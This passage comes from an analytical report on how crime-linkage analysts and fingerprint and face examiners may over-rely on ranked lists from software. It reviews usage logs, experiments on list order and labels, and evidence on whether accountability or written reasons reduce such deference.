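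| P2 | 19 openings, 8.4 min | 22 openings, 7.4 min | 20 openings, 3.7 min |
| P3 | 29 openings, 78.0 min | 22 openings, 59.7 min | 22 openings, 89.2 min |
| P4 | 4 openings, 46.8 min | 1 opening, 0.3 min | 1 opening, 0.2 min |
| P5 | 9 openings, 6.7 min | 11 openings, 8.4 min | did not take part |
| P6 | 38 openings, 128.6 min | 18 openings, 71.6 min | did not take part |

P3 and P6 account for 77% of the total time the matrix was open, but the window was probably in the background for much of that time.

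P4 opened the matrix once in session 2, for 19 seconds, and once in session 3, for 11 seconds. Each time P4 selected one crime, leaving at least 19 of the 20 candidates unchecked in the matrix. P4 may have trusted the ranking, which would be worrying. A reassuring explanation would be that P4 had a low opinion of the tool and went back to the case files, where the same behaviours appear in more detail. P4's decisions might have helped to show which explanation is right, but the paper doesn't report them or discuss this analyst's unusual results.

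In 260 of the 279 openings, analysts compared the index offence with only one other crime. A two-row matrix shows what the crimes have in common but not whether the shared behaviour is distinctive, so the analyst has to know that from elsewhere.

An analyst who has already made a decision might also open the matrix to collect shared behaviours that support it in the report. People can also look at evidence against a suggestion without taking it in. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey and colleagues, 2012) reports an example of this from an experiment in which participants dealt with faults in a simulated spacecraft. For 42 of them, an automated aid diagnosed the faults. The researchers had warned these participants that the aid was not perfect and that they should check it.

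The aid gave 18 correct diagnoses and then a wrong one, which 18 of the 42 people followed. In a group working without the aid, 13 of 14 people diagnosed the same fault correctly. Of the 18 who followed the wrong advice, 11 had looked at every reading they needed to spot the mistake, so they would have looked like careful checkers in a log of their clicks. The people who caught the mistake differed mainly in spending longer on each reading.

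The error rate from the spacecraft simulator experiment can't be applied to crime linkage, because a case file rarely contains one clear answer. But the experiment is a good reason not to assume that each of the 279 openings was an effective check.

### Did they check less as they got used to the tool?

Woodhams and colleagues report that the matrix stayed open for an average of 2.52 minutes in session 1, 1.67 in session 2 and 1.59 in session 3. They attribute the fall partly to the first index offence having more behaviour to examine and partly to growing familiarity with the tool. Growing trust would have the same effect, because an analyst who has stopped reading the matrix carefully will also close it sooner.

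It is doubtful, though, that there was a steady fall to explain. The paper describes these figures as averages per participant, but they are averages per opening. (In session 1, the matrix was open for 274 minutes over 109 openings, which gives 2.52.) They also cover different people, because P5 and P6 missed the last session and P6 tended to leave the window open for a long time. This table includes only the four analysts who completed all three sessions:

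| | Session 1 | Session 2 | Session 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openings | 62 | 69 | 72 |
| Total time open | 139 min | 84 min | 114 min |
| Average per opening | 2.25 min | 1.22 min | 1.59 min |

These four opened the matrix slightly more often with each session, and the average opening was longer in session 3 than in session 2. P4 alone accounts for 84% of the fall in total time between sessions 1 and 2. The data therefore don't show that analysts as a group checked less with experience, whether from familiarity or trust.

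Individual analysts changed in different directions. P1 used the matrix more with each session. P2 opened it about 20 times per session, but the average time it stayed open fell from 26 seconds to 11, which is short for comparing several dozen behaviours. P2 may have become more practised or more trusting, and the log can't show which.

The questionnaire scores also rose from session to session, and the researchers again suggest familiarity as the reason. The last session's average also leaves out P5 and P6. If they liked the tool less than the others did, their absence alone would have raised the average.

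Analysts gave LATIS mixed ratings for usefulness and disagreed noticeably about whether it made them more productive, which suggests that some were not especially impressed. But analysts who doubt that a tool saves them time can still be swayed by a high score, such as 0.91, at the top of its list.

### The faulty radar plot

During the study, the analysts pointed out that the radar plot was displaying wrong data, a fault the developers had apparently missed. The researchers traced it to the algorithm that calculated the plot's values and discarded all their results about the plot.

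The paper doesn't report how many of the six noticed, how long it took them, or whether anyone had relied on the plot before then. The plural "participants" implies that at least two noticed, so up to four may not have.

A display fault may also be much easier to spot than a false link. The radar plot shows the same five features as the coloured cells in the ranked list, so a wrong plot can contradict the cells on the same screen. When the model ranks an unrelated crime first, the score, the bar, the cells and a working radar plot will all be consistent, because they come from the same measurements. The evidence against the link may be in a victim's statement that the analyst has to open in another system. An analyst who notices a faulty plot was paying attention to the screen, but might still miss a convincing wrong suggestion.

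The fault may even have made the analysts more careful. In a second experiment, Manzey and colleagues found that a failure of the automated aid had a stronger effect on people than a period of correct advice. An analyst who has just noticed wrong data in LATIS has good reason to check the rest of the screen. Once the developers fix the plot, analysts may check less than they did in the study.

### Does LATIS support established practice or replace it?

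Woodhams and colleagues conclude that analysts used the predictions "as decision support rather than as a substitute for established practice". As a description of how the analysts dealt with the 20 crimes on the screen, this is plausible. They looked up information elsewhere, and most of them opened the matrix often. One analyst wanted to remove features that they considered irrelevant to a particular case, which suggests that they had their own view of what mattered. (Hiding a feature would not remove its effect on the score unless LATIS also recalculated the ranking.)

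However, established practice at SCAS also includes finding the candidates, which LATIS does automatically. The analysts in the study were free to run their own searches, but the paper doesn't report whether anyone did. If nobody did, the analysts considered no crime below row 20. They would then have deferred to the ranking about which crimes to check, even if they checked the listed ones conscientiously.

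The paper also doesn't report whether the analysts found the true links, how many false ones they accepted, or where the true links ranked, so readers can't tell whether the checking worked. If the true link was in the first row every time, an analyst who copied that row would have been as accurate as one who spent two hours reading files.

A list whose most tempting candidate was wrong would have distinguished between those two analysts. The researchers didn't deliberately plant any errors, though analysts may have had to reject some wrong suggestions, because some of the 20 candidates in each series were probably unrelated to the index offence. The researchers also didn't include a list without a true link, although most index offences in live work probably have no known linked crime.

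The researchers also didn't have anyone work on comparable series without the tool, so they can't say whether LATIS changed which crimes the analysts selected. An analyst who agreed with the top-ranked suggestion might have found the same crime by hand.

Even a perfect measure of over-reliance would have been imprecise with so few people. If the study had tested all six analysts and found that none over-relied on the list, the upper 95% confidence limit for the share of similar analysts who do would be

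$$1 - 0.05^{1/6} \approx 0.39$$

Even if none of the six volunteers had over-relied on the list, the result would still have been compatible with nearly four in ten analysts doing so. The calculation treats the volunteers as a random sample, which they weren't.

The setting probably encouraged careful work too. The analysts had only one list per session and worked at their own pace, with their chins on a rest for the eye tracker and two researchers watching. An analyst with a queue of cases and nobody watching might open fewer files.

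The research team was not independent of the tool. The paper's 12 authors include developers of LATIS and two NCA employees. The NCA helped to fund the work, and SCAS management reviewed the findings. These ties are a reason to be more careful with the interpretation, but not a good reason to doubt the click counts. The team was also open about the faulty plot and the mixed ratings.

For example, according to the paper's summary of the feedback, analysts described the matrix as essential for validating links, but the detailed feedback records only one participant saying that they used its information to support their decisions. The researchers also excluded comments about the underlying algorithm because they were studying usability. That was reasonable for their purpose, but those comments could have been among the best clues to how far the analysts trusted the ranking.

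### What investigators say about trust

Some of the same researchers had earlier interviewed 12 police investigators at a UK agency about what they would want from a planned AI system for a type of crime that the paper doesn't disclose (Nowack, Alrajeh and colleagues, 2025, *Towards User-Centred Design of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Law Enforcement*). The agency didn't allow recordings, so the findings come from the interviewers' notes.

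According to those notes, one investigator had not seen any automated tool work as well as interpreting the material by hand. Another would want to use the tool before trusting it, and to get a clear warning when its output was uncertain. Investigators also complained about false positives from their existing tools. They don't sound likely to accept a ranking blindly, but they were describing how they expected to behave with a tool they had not yet used.

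The interviews also show how over-reliance could develop in people who start out sceptical. Nowack and colleagues write that a high confidence score indicates to users that they could trust the output. This is reasonable only if the scores are calibrated. Experience with a tool is also a weak basis for trust in crime linkage, because analysts often don't find out whether a suggested link was true. After a year of using the list, they may be much more comfortable with it while knowing little more about its accuracy.

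### Patternizr and other tools in routine use

Records from everyday use could cover far more decisions than a study of six people. The New York City Police Department (NYPD) made Patternizr available to its staff in December 2016. *A Recommendation Engine to Aid in Identifying Crime Patterns* (Chohlas-Wood and Levine, 2019), written by two people who helped to develop the tool, gives figures on its use from January to July 2018. Staff ran about 400 crime reports a week through it, or about 30% of all recorded burglaries, robberies and grand larcenies. Civilian crime analysts accounted for about 80% of the use. They created more than 90 preliminary patterns (the department's term for series) a week.

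Dividing 90 by 400 doesn't give an acceptance rate, because an analyst may run several searches to build one pattern and may already have suspected some of the links. The figures don't show whether analysts chose the first result or the fortieth, or how often they rejected the top one. Specialist units also had to review every preliminary pattern, and the paper doesn't report how many they approved.

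Patternizr's accuracy tests show why that information would be useful. The developers ran the tool on 150 past patterns for each of the three types of crime. In about four fifths of them, at least one true match appeared in the first ten results, which is how many the screen shows at a time. In the other fifth, an analyst who read only the first screen would have found no match, even though the crime belonged to a pattern. The screen would still have been full, because the developers used a ranked list instead of a minimum score so that analysts would always have a starting point.

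Analysts who think a particular detail matters can search the results for it or filter them by distance, time and type of premises. The remaining results stay in the model's order. The paper doesn't report how often analysts used these filters or how far down the list they then went, though both would be useful evidence of independent thinking.

Chohlas-Wood and Levine, who developed Patternizr, describe some successes. In one, an analyst was working on a robbery in which someone shoplifting power drills had attacked an employee with a hypodermic needle. Patternizr returned a robbery in a distant precinct that involved a drill and a needle. Investigators connected two more thefts to the same person, who later pleaded guilty to larceny and assault. The analyst could see for herself why the match was convincing, and a manual search of her own precinct would probably have missed it. But the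 developers chose the example to show the tool's value and give no examples of analysts accepting a false match.

The NYPD's senior crime analyst, Debra Piehl, said of Patternizr that "the science doesn't overwhelm the art". Her opinion carries some weight because she manages analysts who use the tool, but it doesn't measure whether they defer to the ranking. Critics have raised the opposite concern, and Griffard's law review article about Patternizr, *A Bias-Free Predictive Policing Tool?*, includes cognitive bias among the criticisms of predictive policing.

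Retraining could make over-reliance harder to detect. The developers trained the original Patternizr models on patterns from 2006 to 2015, before analysts had the tool. If the department retrains them on later patterns, the new data will include links that analysts made from the tool's suggestions. Any false link that an analyst accepted and nobody caught would then count as a correct answer, and a model that repeated the mistake would appear more accurate.

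For *LL35* (2026), New York City's annual report on algorithmic tools, agencies must state how often they use each tool and how autonomous it is, but they don't have to state how often staff accept or reject its output. The public schools volunteered this kind of information for a help-desk chatbot, reporting that it handled about 30% of voice calls without passing them to a person.

Nobody appears to have published an acceptance or override rate for Patternizr, LATIS or any other crime-linkage tool. Some of the necessary data for LATIS may already exist, because its temporary log recorded which crimes each analyst selected for the matrix. The researchers could compare those selections with the crimes' positions on the list. For example, P1's 29 openings in session 3 would suggest a fairly independent search if they were spread across all 20 rows, but if nearly all were for the first three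 crimes, P1 may have relied on the ranking to decide which crimes to examine closely.

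## What have ranked lists done to the judgement of fingerprint and face examiners?

Fingerprint and face examiners work much like a linkage analyst using LATIS. They start from a print left at a crime scene or a photo of an unknown person. Software searches a database that may hold millions of records and returns the most similar candidates in order, and the examiner decides whether any of them is a match. AAAS (2017), a review of fingerprint evidence for the American Association for the Advancement of Science, states that systems that search for crime-scene prints are not designed to determine whether two prints came from the same finger.

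Police have used systems that produce ranked lists since the late 1970s. Researchers can put a known right answer at different positions in a list and count how often people miss it. They have run such experiments on these systems, but nobody has yet run them on a crime-linkage tool.

### Moving the right fingerprint down the list

*Quantified Assessment of AFIS Contextual Information on Accuracy and Reliability* (Dror and Wertheim, 2011) tested 23 working fingerprint examiners. During their normal casework, they received a total of 3,680 lists, about 160 each, in the format of an automated fingerprint identification system (AFIS). Each list had 15 prints, making 55,200 comparisons in all. Some lists contained the matching print, which the researchers had put in one of four positions, from the top of the list to the bottom.

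Fingerprint examiners were influenced by a print's position in the list as well as by its ridges. Position affected how often they missed the true match, either by excluding it or by calling the comparison inconclusive. They were also more likely to make a false identification at the top of the list, even when the right print was further down.

The effect of position was strongest when examiners spent little time on a comparison. Examiners also spent more time on whichever print was first, according to a summary in *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* (Stewart and Kukucka, 2025).

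Most true AFIS matches do come first, so an examiner in a hurry is right to start there. But these examiners over-relied on the ranking, in the sense used here, because they kept favouring the top when the researchers had made the order uninformative and the right print was on the same list. Gibb and Riemen (2023), in *Toward better AFIS practice and process in the forensic fingerprint environment*, warn that better software could strengthen the habit. If 95% of true matches are in first place, examiners may start to skip the rest.

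The scores beside the prints had no effect on the examiners. This matters for LATIS because analysts in the eye-tracking study stopped reading the scores partway down the list. If linkage analysts are like fingerprint examiners, the order of the list can still influence them when they ignore the scores.

### How often do people choose the wrong face?

White, Dunn and colleagues (2015), in *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, tested staff at the Australian Passport Office, which uses face recognition to catch people applying under a second name. Each list showed eight faces that commercial software had picked from more than a million passport photos. In half of the lists, the researchers replaced the lowest-scoring face with an older photo of the applicant. They also shuffled the faces, so the results show how hard such lists are to judge but not whether people defer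 to the ranking.

Participants had 18 seconds per list. Staff who check these lists in their daily work got 48% of them right, the same as a comparison group of students and members of the public. Seven specialist examiners got 69% right. Years of service made no difference within either group of staff.

The specialists did better because they chose fewer wrong faces. When the applicant's older photo was in the list, they wrongly said it was absent about as often as everyone else did. This is weak evidence because there were only seven specialists, but it suggests that expertise may protect people from commission errors more than from omission errors.

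These lists are hard partly because the software is good at finding lookalikes. A search of a million faces will usually turn up several people who resemble the applicant, and they are much more confusing than faces a researcher could find by hand. *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images* (2026) cites a comparison of older and newer face-matching software. With the more accurate software, examiners chose the right face less often when it was in the list and rejected the whole list less often when it wasn't. Another experiment the paper cites compared lists of 10, 50 and 100 faces. Longer lists led to more false alarms and fewer correct choices.

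In October 2026, Edakoth, Howard and colleagues published *Detection of false positives by human reviewers*, a much larger test of how well people catch software's mistakes. They showed 801 untrained reviewers pairs of faces that four commercial algorithms had scored as highly similar. Most of the pairs showed different people. Some would pass as a match only at a loose setting, where the algorithm wrongly matches between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000 pairs of different people, while others would pass even at a strict setting, where it wrongly matches between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a million.

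Reviewers accepted 8.5% of the false matches from the loose band and 21% of those from the strict band. Their error rate more than doubled, and their detection rate fell from about 91% to 79%, not by more than half as stated in the paper's discussion. The share of false matches they accepted also varied nearly twofold between algorithms of similar accuracy.

A strict setting still lets fewer mistakes through overall. Out of a million comparisons between different people, about 900 would fall in the loose band and 9 in the strict one. At the measured rates, reviewers would accept about 77 of the 900 and 2 of the 9. These numbers are rough because the researchers tested only the hardest pairs in each band, but they show that better software makes fewer mistakes and that a person is less likely to catch the ones that remain.

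The same should hold for linkage. A better model would rank fewer unrelated crimes highly, but those that remained would closely resemble the series. Edakoth and colleagues' results also suggest that analysts may not be best at catching the mistakes of the model with the highest AUC.

| Reviewers | Task | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| Fingerprint examiners, in an FBI study cited by Gibb and Riemen | Compare two prints | 0.1% false identifications, 7.5% false exclusions |
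| Specialist face examiners (White and colleagues) | Find a face among eight | 31% of lists wrong |
| Passport review staff (same study) | Same | 52% of lists wrong |
| Students and public (same study) | Same | 52% of lists wrong |
| Untrained reviewers (Edakoth and colleagues) | Compare two faces | 8.5–21% of false matches accepted, 33% of true matches not recognised |

The fingerprint figures look far better, partly because examiners could call a comparison inconclusive without it counting as an error. AAAS reports that examiners in this study reached a definite conclusion on fewer than half of the pairs that really matched, and that 14% of those conclusions were wrong.

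### What a "same person" label does

None of the reviewers in Edakoth and colleagues' study knew what the algorithm had decided. Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, tested what happens when people are told. They analysed the answers of 343 volunteers, who each judged 12 pairs of faces. Some saw no labels. The others saw each pair labelled "same person" or "different people" and believed that either a computer or another person had made that decision. Each pair carried one label for half of these volunteers and the opposite label for the rest, so the labels were unrelated to the truth.

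| Label | Different people judged the same | Same person recognised | $d'$ | $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Same person" | 25% | 72% | 1.24 | 0.05 |
| None | 19% | 70% | 1.39 | 0.16 |
| "Different people" | 17% | 66% | 1.38 | 0.27 |

The last two columns separate two ways in which a label could do harm. If $H$ is the share of true matches that people recognise and $F$ is the share of false ones that they accept, then

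$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\frac{z(H) + z(F)}{2}$$

where $z$ converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. A high $d'$ means that people are good at telling true matches from false ones. A high $c$ means that they demand a lot of resemblance before they say "same person".

The labels made no clear difference to $d'$, so the volunteers could still tell faces apart about as well as before. But $c$ was clearly lower with the label "same person" than with "different people", which means they needed less resemblance to accept a match. If a high score has the same effect on linkage analysts, it won't show up in records of where they looked or how often they opened the behavioural matrix.

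The volunteers' opinions of the source didn't protect them either. Beforehand, 18% said they did not trust other people to identify someone and 8% said the same of computers, but labels from both sources swayed people equally. This is one reason to be cautious about investigators' statements of how sceptical they would be of a linkage tool.

Other experiments help to show when labels have more influence. Barragan, Howard and colleagues (2022), in *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions*, found that labels had a stronger effect when masks made the faces harder to compare. The 2025 experiment in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* found that people relied more on automation when they were under time pressure. The same paper reports that in an early study, people followed on-screen labels even after researchers had told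 them to ignore the labels.

In that early study, the labels were correct on 60% of trials and wrong on 20%, with the rest unresolved, so people who followed them could have gained more than they lost. *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches*, a 2024 paper, describes the ideal as people correcting the software's errors and deferring to it when they are wrong. It concludes from earlier studies that real teams fall far short of this.

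Most of the people in these experiments were not professionals, so the exact percentages are a poor guide to what specialists would do. But ranked lists may still influence specialists. Stewart and Kukucka cite a study in which biasing information affected experienced crime-scene investigators and students equally.

### Do scores matter less than order?

In Stewart and Kukucka's experiment, 149 American adults compared a robber's face with three candidates from a supposed face-recognition search. The candidates had confidence scores of 98, 90 and 84, which the researchers had assigned at random. Participants rated the face with the score of 98 as the most similar to the robber's. But when they had to identify the robber, they chose the three faces about equally often (35%, 32% and 34%). Stewart and Kukucka write in their discussion that automation bias impeded the identifications, but this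 result doesn't support that claim.

Background information had a larger effect. In a second task, the three candidates were given life stories at random instead of scores. Participants chose the man who had supposedly committed similar crimes 51% of the time and the man who had served in the US Coast Guard 23% of the time. In the other 26% of cases, they chose a man who couldn't have committed the robbery because he was in prison at the time, most likely because they weren't reading carefully. Only 21 of the 149 participants made fewer than two errors on a six-item attention check, so the results may have little bearing on professionals who take their time.

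Naser, Tessitore and colleagues (2026), in *Testing the effects of presentation modality and presence of similarity percentages*, used a more realistic police list. They copied the format of the Italian police system, which always returns 50 faces in order of similarity with a percentage beside each. The 180 untrained participants studied a face for five seconds and then looked for it in a list, where they could view it again beside any candidate. When the person was not in the list, participants still picked someone 28% to 41% of the time, depending on the layout.

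The percentages had no statistically significant effect on accuracy overall. But when participants saw one face at a time and the right one was absent, they made false identifications in 24% of lists without percentages, 44% with them, and 52% when the researchers had told them to ignore the percentages. With only 20 people in each group, this difference could be due to chance (the test of whether the effect differed between layouts gave p = 0.08), but the study can't rule out a serious problem either.

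In three experiments, scores had little or no clear effect on people's final choices. Only Dror and Wertheim's experiment tested whether order affects working examiners, and it found that it does. The Dutch police have considered hiding the scores and shuffling the list. On this evidence, shuffling the list would probably help more than hiding the scores.

### From candidate to suspect

After the Madrid train bombings of 2004, a print on a bag of detonators led the FBI to Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon. Three FBI examiners and an independent examiner whom Mayfield had hired all concluded that the print was his. The authorities held him for two weeks, until investigators found that the print was a better match for another man, Ouhnane Daoud. Mayfield later received an apology and a financial settlement. Gibb and Riemen call this the first error related to an automated fingerprint identification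 system (AFIS) to be reported around the world.

A second examiner normally verifies any identification made from a search, but verification did not prevent this error. The agreement of four examiners was weaker evidence than it looked, because all four were comparing the same two prints. A database search returns a wrong candidate because its ridges look so similar to those of the searched print, and that similarity could mislead all four examiners in the same way.

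The US Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General (OIG) investigated the error. In a passage that AAAS quotes, it says that after finding as many as ten unusual similarities, the examiners "began to 'find' additional features" in the crime-scene print. Mayfield's print, the candidate match, had led them to see features that weren't really there.

Something similar could easily happen in linkage. Suppose the victim of the index offence says that her attacker "asked about a bus". An analyst opens the first file on the list, in which a man asked for directions to a bus station, and then rereads the victim's account. The analyst now takes her vague remark as a sign of the same approach, although it could equally have been small talk.

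In January 2020, police arrested Robert Williams near Detroit for a theft he had not committed. The case began with a face-recognition search. *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images* reports that the search produced 243 images, from which an examiner at the Michigan State Police chose the ninth.

The examiner passed over eight faces that the software ranked higher, although critics often cite this arrest as an example of blind trust in software. The length of the list may be a better explanation. If a list contains 243 faces chosen for their resemblance to a thief, there is a good chance that at least one will convince somebody, even if the thief is not on it. According to *Evaluating bias in forensic evidence*, the officers who came for Williams showed him a photo with the words "felony warrant". By then, nothing about the accusation showed how tentative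 its origin was.

Police would call the result of each search a lead, but that label protects an innocent person only if someone then tests the lead with evidence that didn't come from the search. In Mayfield's case, the extra opinions added no new evidence because everyone was looking at the same print. A crime-linkage report could go wrong in the same way if a second analyst checked it against the same coded behaviours that produced the score.

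Training is another weak point. Stewart and Kukucka cite a 2023 report by the US government's audit office, which found that only 5% of the FBI agents who used face recognition had completed formal training. Across seven agencies, untrained staff had run nearly 60,000 searches.

### How far does this apply to crime linkage?

Linkage analysts are probably easier to sway than fingerprint examiners, because they rarely have one detail that settles the question. A fingerprint examiner can compare two prints directly and point to the ridge that differs, whereas a linkage analyst compares accounts of offenders' behaviour, often from frightened victims, and the same offender may behave differently next time. The algorithm's label had more influence when faces were masked, and Stewart and Kukucka report that irrelevant case information also had more effect on difficult fingerprints than on easy ones.

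Fingerprint laboratories can protect examiners from bias by hiding everything except the prints, because a suspect's criminal record does not affect the shape of a ridge. This would be much harder in crime linkage, where the evidence includes a man's earlier attacks, his age, his address and the dates he was in prison. Analysts need this information, even though a conviction for a similar crime can make an innocent man look guilty.

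Known answers are also much rarer in crime linkage. Dror and Wertheim could count errors because they knew which print was right. An equivalent experiment with SCAS would have to use solved series, which may be easier than live ones. Linkage analysts learn less from experience, since investigators often can't tell them whether a suggested link was true. White and colleagues suggest feedback as one possible reason for the specialist face examiners' better results.

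Linkage analysts may also learn different lessons from experience than fingerprint examiners do. Most true fingerprint matches are in first place, so examiners learn to trust the top of the list. Most index offences have no known linked crime in the database, so a linkage analyst who checks carefully will find that the first row is usually wrong. That could make analysts healthily sceptical, but it could also lead them to expect nothing and miss the rare true link. White and colleagues raise a similar concern about passport checks, where only about 1 application in 400 may be fraudulent, whereas half the lists in their experiment contained a true match.

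One advantage linkage analysts have is time. The passport staff had 18 seconds for eight faces, while the analysts in the LATIS study typically spent 75 to 120 minutes on a list of 20 crimes, or about four to six minutes per crime. Position mattered most in quick comparisons, and time pressure increases reliance on labels, so ranking may affect analysts at SCAS less than it affects fingerprint examiners. This applies less to a local analyst who has ten minutes for a burglary.

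Linkage analysts also have the advantage of evidence outside the model's data, whereas a fingerprint examiner studies much the same ridges as the software. An analyst can read a witness statement, check a custody record or notice a phrase that no one coded, and any of these can show that a suggestion is wrong, however high its score.

The examiners in Dror and Wertheim's experiment had all 15 prints in their list and still missed some of the true matches. But a linkage analyst sees only a row of numbers and colours for each crime until they open its file, so the order of the list could do most of its harm by influencing which files the analyst never opens.

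## Does having to give reasons reduce over-reliance?

Nobody has tested whether writing reasons makes crime-linkage analysts less likely to follow a wrong ranking. Related evidence from flight simulators, a forecasting tournament, mock criminal cases and a university writing class is mixed but fairly encouraging. In the experiment closest to the duty on analysts, having to write reasons cut the share of bad AI suggestions that students accepted from 65% to 41%.

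### Two accounts of what a reason does

The argument for the duty goes like this:

1. Before deciding, the analyst knows that they will have to justify the decision.
2. They expect a reader to ask awkward questions, so they look for more evidence, including evidence against the link.
3. Some of it contradicts the tool. For example, a hospital record might place the man convicted of the top-ranked crime in another city on the night of the index offence.
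4. The analyst rejects the link.

Requiring written reasons can fail to reduce over-reliance in several ways. An analyst who thinks nobody will read the reasons has no need to prepare for awkward questions. One who knows that the reader likes the tool may look only for evidence that supports its suggestions. And sometimes there is no contradicting evidence to find.

On the rival account, the analyst sees a score of 0.91, accepts the link and only then writes reasons to justify it. This is easy, because the screen already shows that the behaviour is similar and the crimes are close together. Reasons written this way wouldn't prevent any errors, and they could hide them, because the record would look as if the analyst had checked the link.

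An experiment can help separate the two accounts. If people only write reasons to fit decisions they have already made, those who must write reasons will accept as many wrong suggestions as those who don't. If having to give reasons reduces over-reliance, they will accept fewer. They should still accept the correct ones, because otherwise they may just have become warier of all suggestions.

### Accountability in the cockpit

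*Automation*, Linda Skitka's final report to NASA, describes experiments with students on a simulated flying task. The students kept a marker on a moving target while watching gauges and a map. An automated aid announced events and told them which button to press. The researchers told the students that the gauges and map were always right but that the aid was sometimes wrong. In one experiment, students still followed an average of 3.92 of the aid's six wrong instructions.

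Another experiment, with 144 students, tested whether ordering people to check an automated aid reduces errors. Students told that they *could* check the aid against the gauges followed 3.84 of six wrong instructions on average, and those told that they *must* check followed 3.31, a difference that was not statistically significant. Neither adding the word "Verify" to each instruction nor adding a second crew member helped. Only training about the errors reduced commission errors, and nothing in the experiment reduced omission errors.

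People may over-rely less on automation when they expect to answer for their performance than when they are ordered to check. Burdick, Skitka and colleagues (1996) reported in *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias* that people who saw themselves as accountable for their accuracy or performance showed significantly less automation bias in a simulated cockpit. According to *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure* (Wilkins, 2019), a master's thesis that reviews this research, a further experiment by Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick (2000) showed that accountability reduced both omission and commission errors. The thesis also quotes their description of accountability as "pressure to attend to more information", which is close to step 2 of the argument for the duty.

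The result with professional pilots was less encouraging. In *Automation bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had pilots trained on modern automated cockpits, the closest equivalent to SCAS analysts, fly simulated scenarios where they could make either kind of error. Making the pilots accountable had no significant effect on their performance, but those who said they *felt* accountable did better.

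This second finding is only a correlation from an analysis done after the fact. Conscientious pilots may both feel more accountable and check more, without one causing the other. Most pilots may also have felt answerable for their flying already, so the experimenters' demand added little. The same could easily be true of analysts who already have to justify their links to a detective. A new form would then change their decisions less than it would change a student's.

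Shah and Bliss (2017), in *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid’s Reliability Affect Human Performance*, had 52 students identify targets in a simulated combat task with an automated aid. Students whose aid was 60% reliable made more identification errors than those whose aid was 80% reliable, but there was no such difference among students whom the researchers had made accountable. This fits the argument for requiring reasons, since a worse aid does less harm to someone who checks it. But if the students were split evenly between the four combinations of aid reliability and accountability, each group had only 13 students, so the study could have missed a real difference by chance.

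In these studies, people were accountable for their performance in general, which is different from having to write a reason for each decision. Wilkins also summarises a 1999 review by Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock, which found that accountability usually helps most when people know about it before they decide and don't know their audience's views. Other work by Tetlock found that accountable people gave less weight to the first information they received. That would be useful with a ranked list, where the ranking is often the first information people see, but the research was about people judging other people, not software.

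### Do people fail to look, or ignore what they see?

Having to find reasons should help most if people follow wrong advice because they never look at the contrary evidence, and less if they look at it but trust the tool anyway.

Skitka tested this with written scenarios about an aeroplane, a car and a nuclear reactor. Participants read the computer's recommendation, the gauge readings and how reliable each source was. Given all this information, they showed no general preference for the computer. Skitka concluded that people in the simulator had mostly failed to look at the gauges, rather than looking at them and discounting the readings.

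If that is right, a duty that makes analysts open the case file could prevent many errors. But the participants made their choices on paper, without a busy screen or a target to track. In the spacecraft experiment by Manzey and colleagues, most people misled by the aid had looked at the readings that showed its mistake. Some people probably don't check the evidence, while others check it and still follow the aid. A written reason is a better remedy for the first problem.

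### Answering for the method or for the result

A duty to write reasons makes people accountable for how they reached a decision (*process accountability*). Under *outcome accountability*, they answer only for whether they were right. Many psychologists have preferred process accountability, partly because pressure for results can make people anxious and more committed to a failing course. But their experiments mostly lasted a single session and used tasks with a known answer and a known best method.

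Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017), in *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, ran a much longer test in a forecasting tournament. Over ten months, 1,850 people estimated the probability of events such as a North Korean missile test. The researchers randomly assigned them to one of three kinds of accountability:

- **Process.** Half of a forecaster's score came from behaviour such as how often they updated their forecasts and how many links they cited. The other half came from other trained forecasters, who rated how useful their written reasons were and how well they applied their training.
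- **Outcome.** Only accuracy counted.
- **Hybrid.** Process and accuracy counted equally.

The researchers measured accuracy with the Brier score. On a question with two possible answers, a forecaster who gave probability $p$ to the answer that turned out to be right scores

$$B = 2(1-p)^2$$

so 0 is perfect, 0.5 is what a forecast of 50% always earns, and 2 is complete confidence in the wrong answer. This table gives the score for each group's average forecast. The last column shows the $p$ that would earn the same score on a single two-answer question.

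| Accountable for | Brier score | Equivalent $p$ |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | 0.277 | 63% |
| Both | 0.297 | 61% |
| Process | 0.330 | 59% |
| Nothing | 0.411 | 55% |

Process accountability did worst of the three. Chang and colleagues had expected it to fall behind in the long run, because people who answer for their method tend to stick to approved practice even when another method would work better. The comparison with forecasters who were not held accountable is less reliable because that group was recruited differently and received no feedback on its results. Accountability may therefore not explain the whole gap.

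Process accountability also made forecasters better at sharing knowledge, and people who read their written reasons became more accurate. In crime linkage, a good rationale might likewise help the detective who reads it more than the analyst who writes it.

SCAS would find it hard to hold analysts accountable for outcomes, even though this worked best in the tournament. A forecaster finds out within months whether North Korea tested a missile, but in the Ontario study police had confirmed or ruled out only a small share of the suggested links. Until police resolve more links, a unit can judge its analysts mainly on their reasoning, even though an analyst can write an excellent rationale for a false link.

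### Judging before seeing the AI's view

Another way to prevent rationalisation is to make people commit to a judgement before they see the tool's. Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, tested this with mock criminal cases. In their first experiment, 150 people in Spain each read three cases with witness statements that pointed clearly to guilt or innocence, and rated the probability of guilt as high, medium or low. A supposed AI system also assessed each case, correctly in the first two and incorrectly in the third.

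Half of the participants judged each case before seeing the AI's view, then confirmed or changed that view. The others did these steps in the opposite order. The table shows the results for the third case. The "medium" figures follow from the other counts.

| | Judged first | Saw the AI first |
|---|---|---|
| Own judgement correct | 66% | 37% |
| With the AI's view on screen: correct | 43% | 34% |
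| With the AI's view on screen: "medium" | 43% | 46% |
| With the AI's view on screen: agreed with the AI | 14% | 20% |

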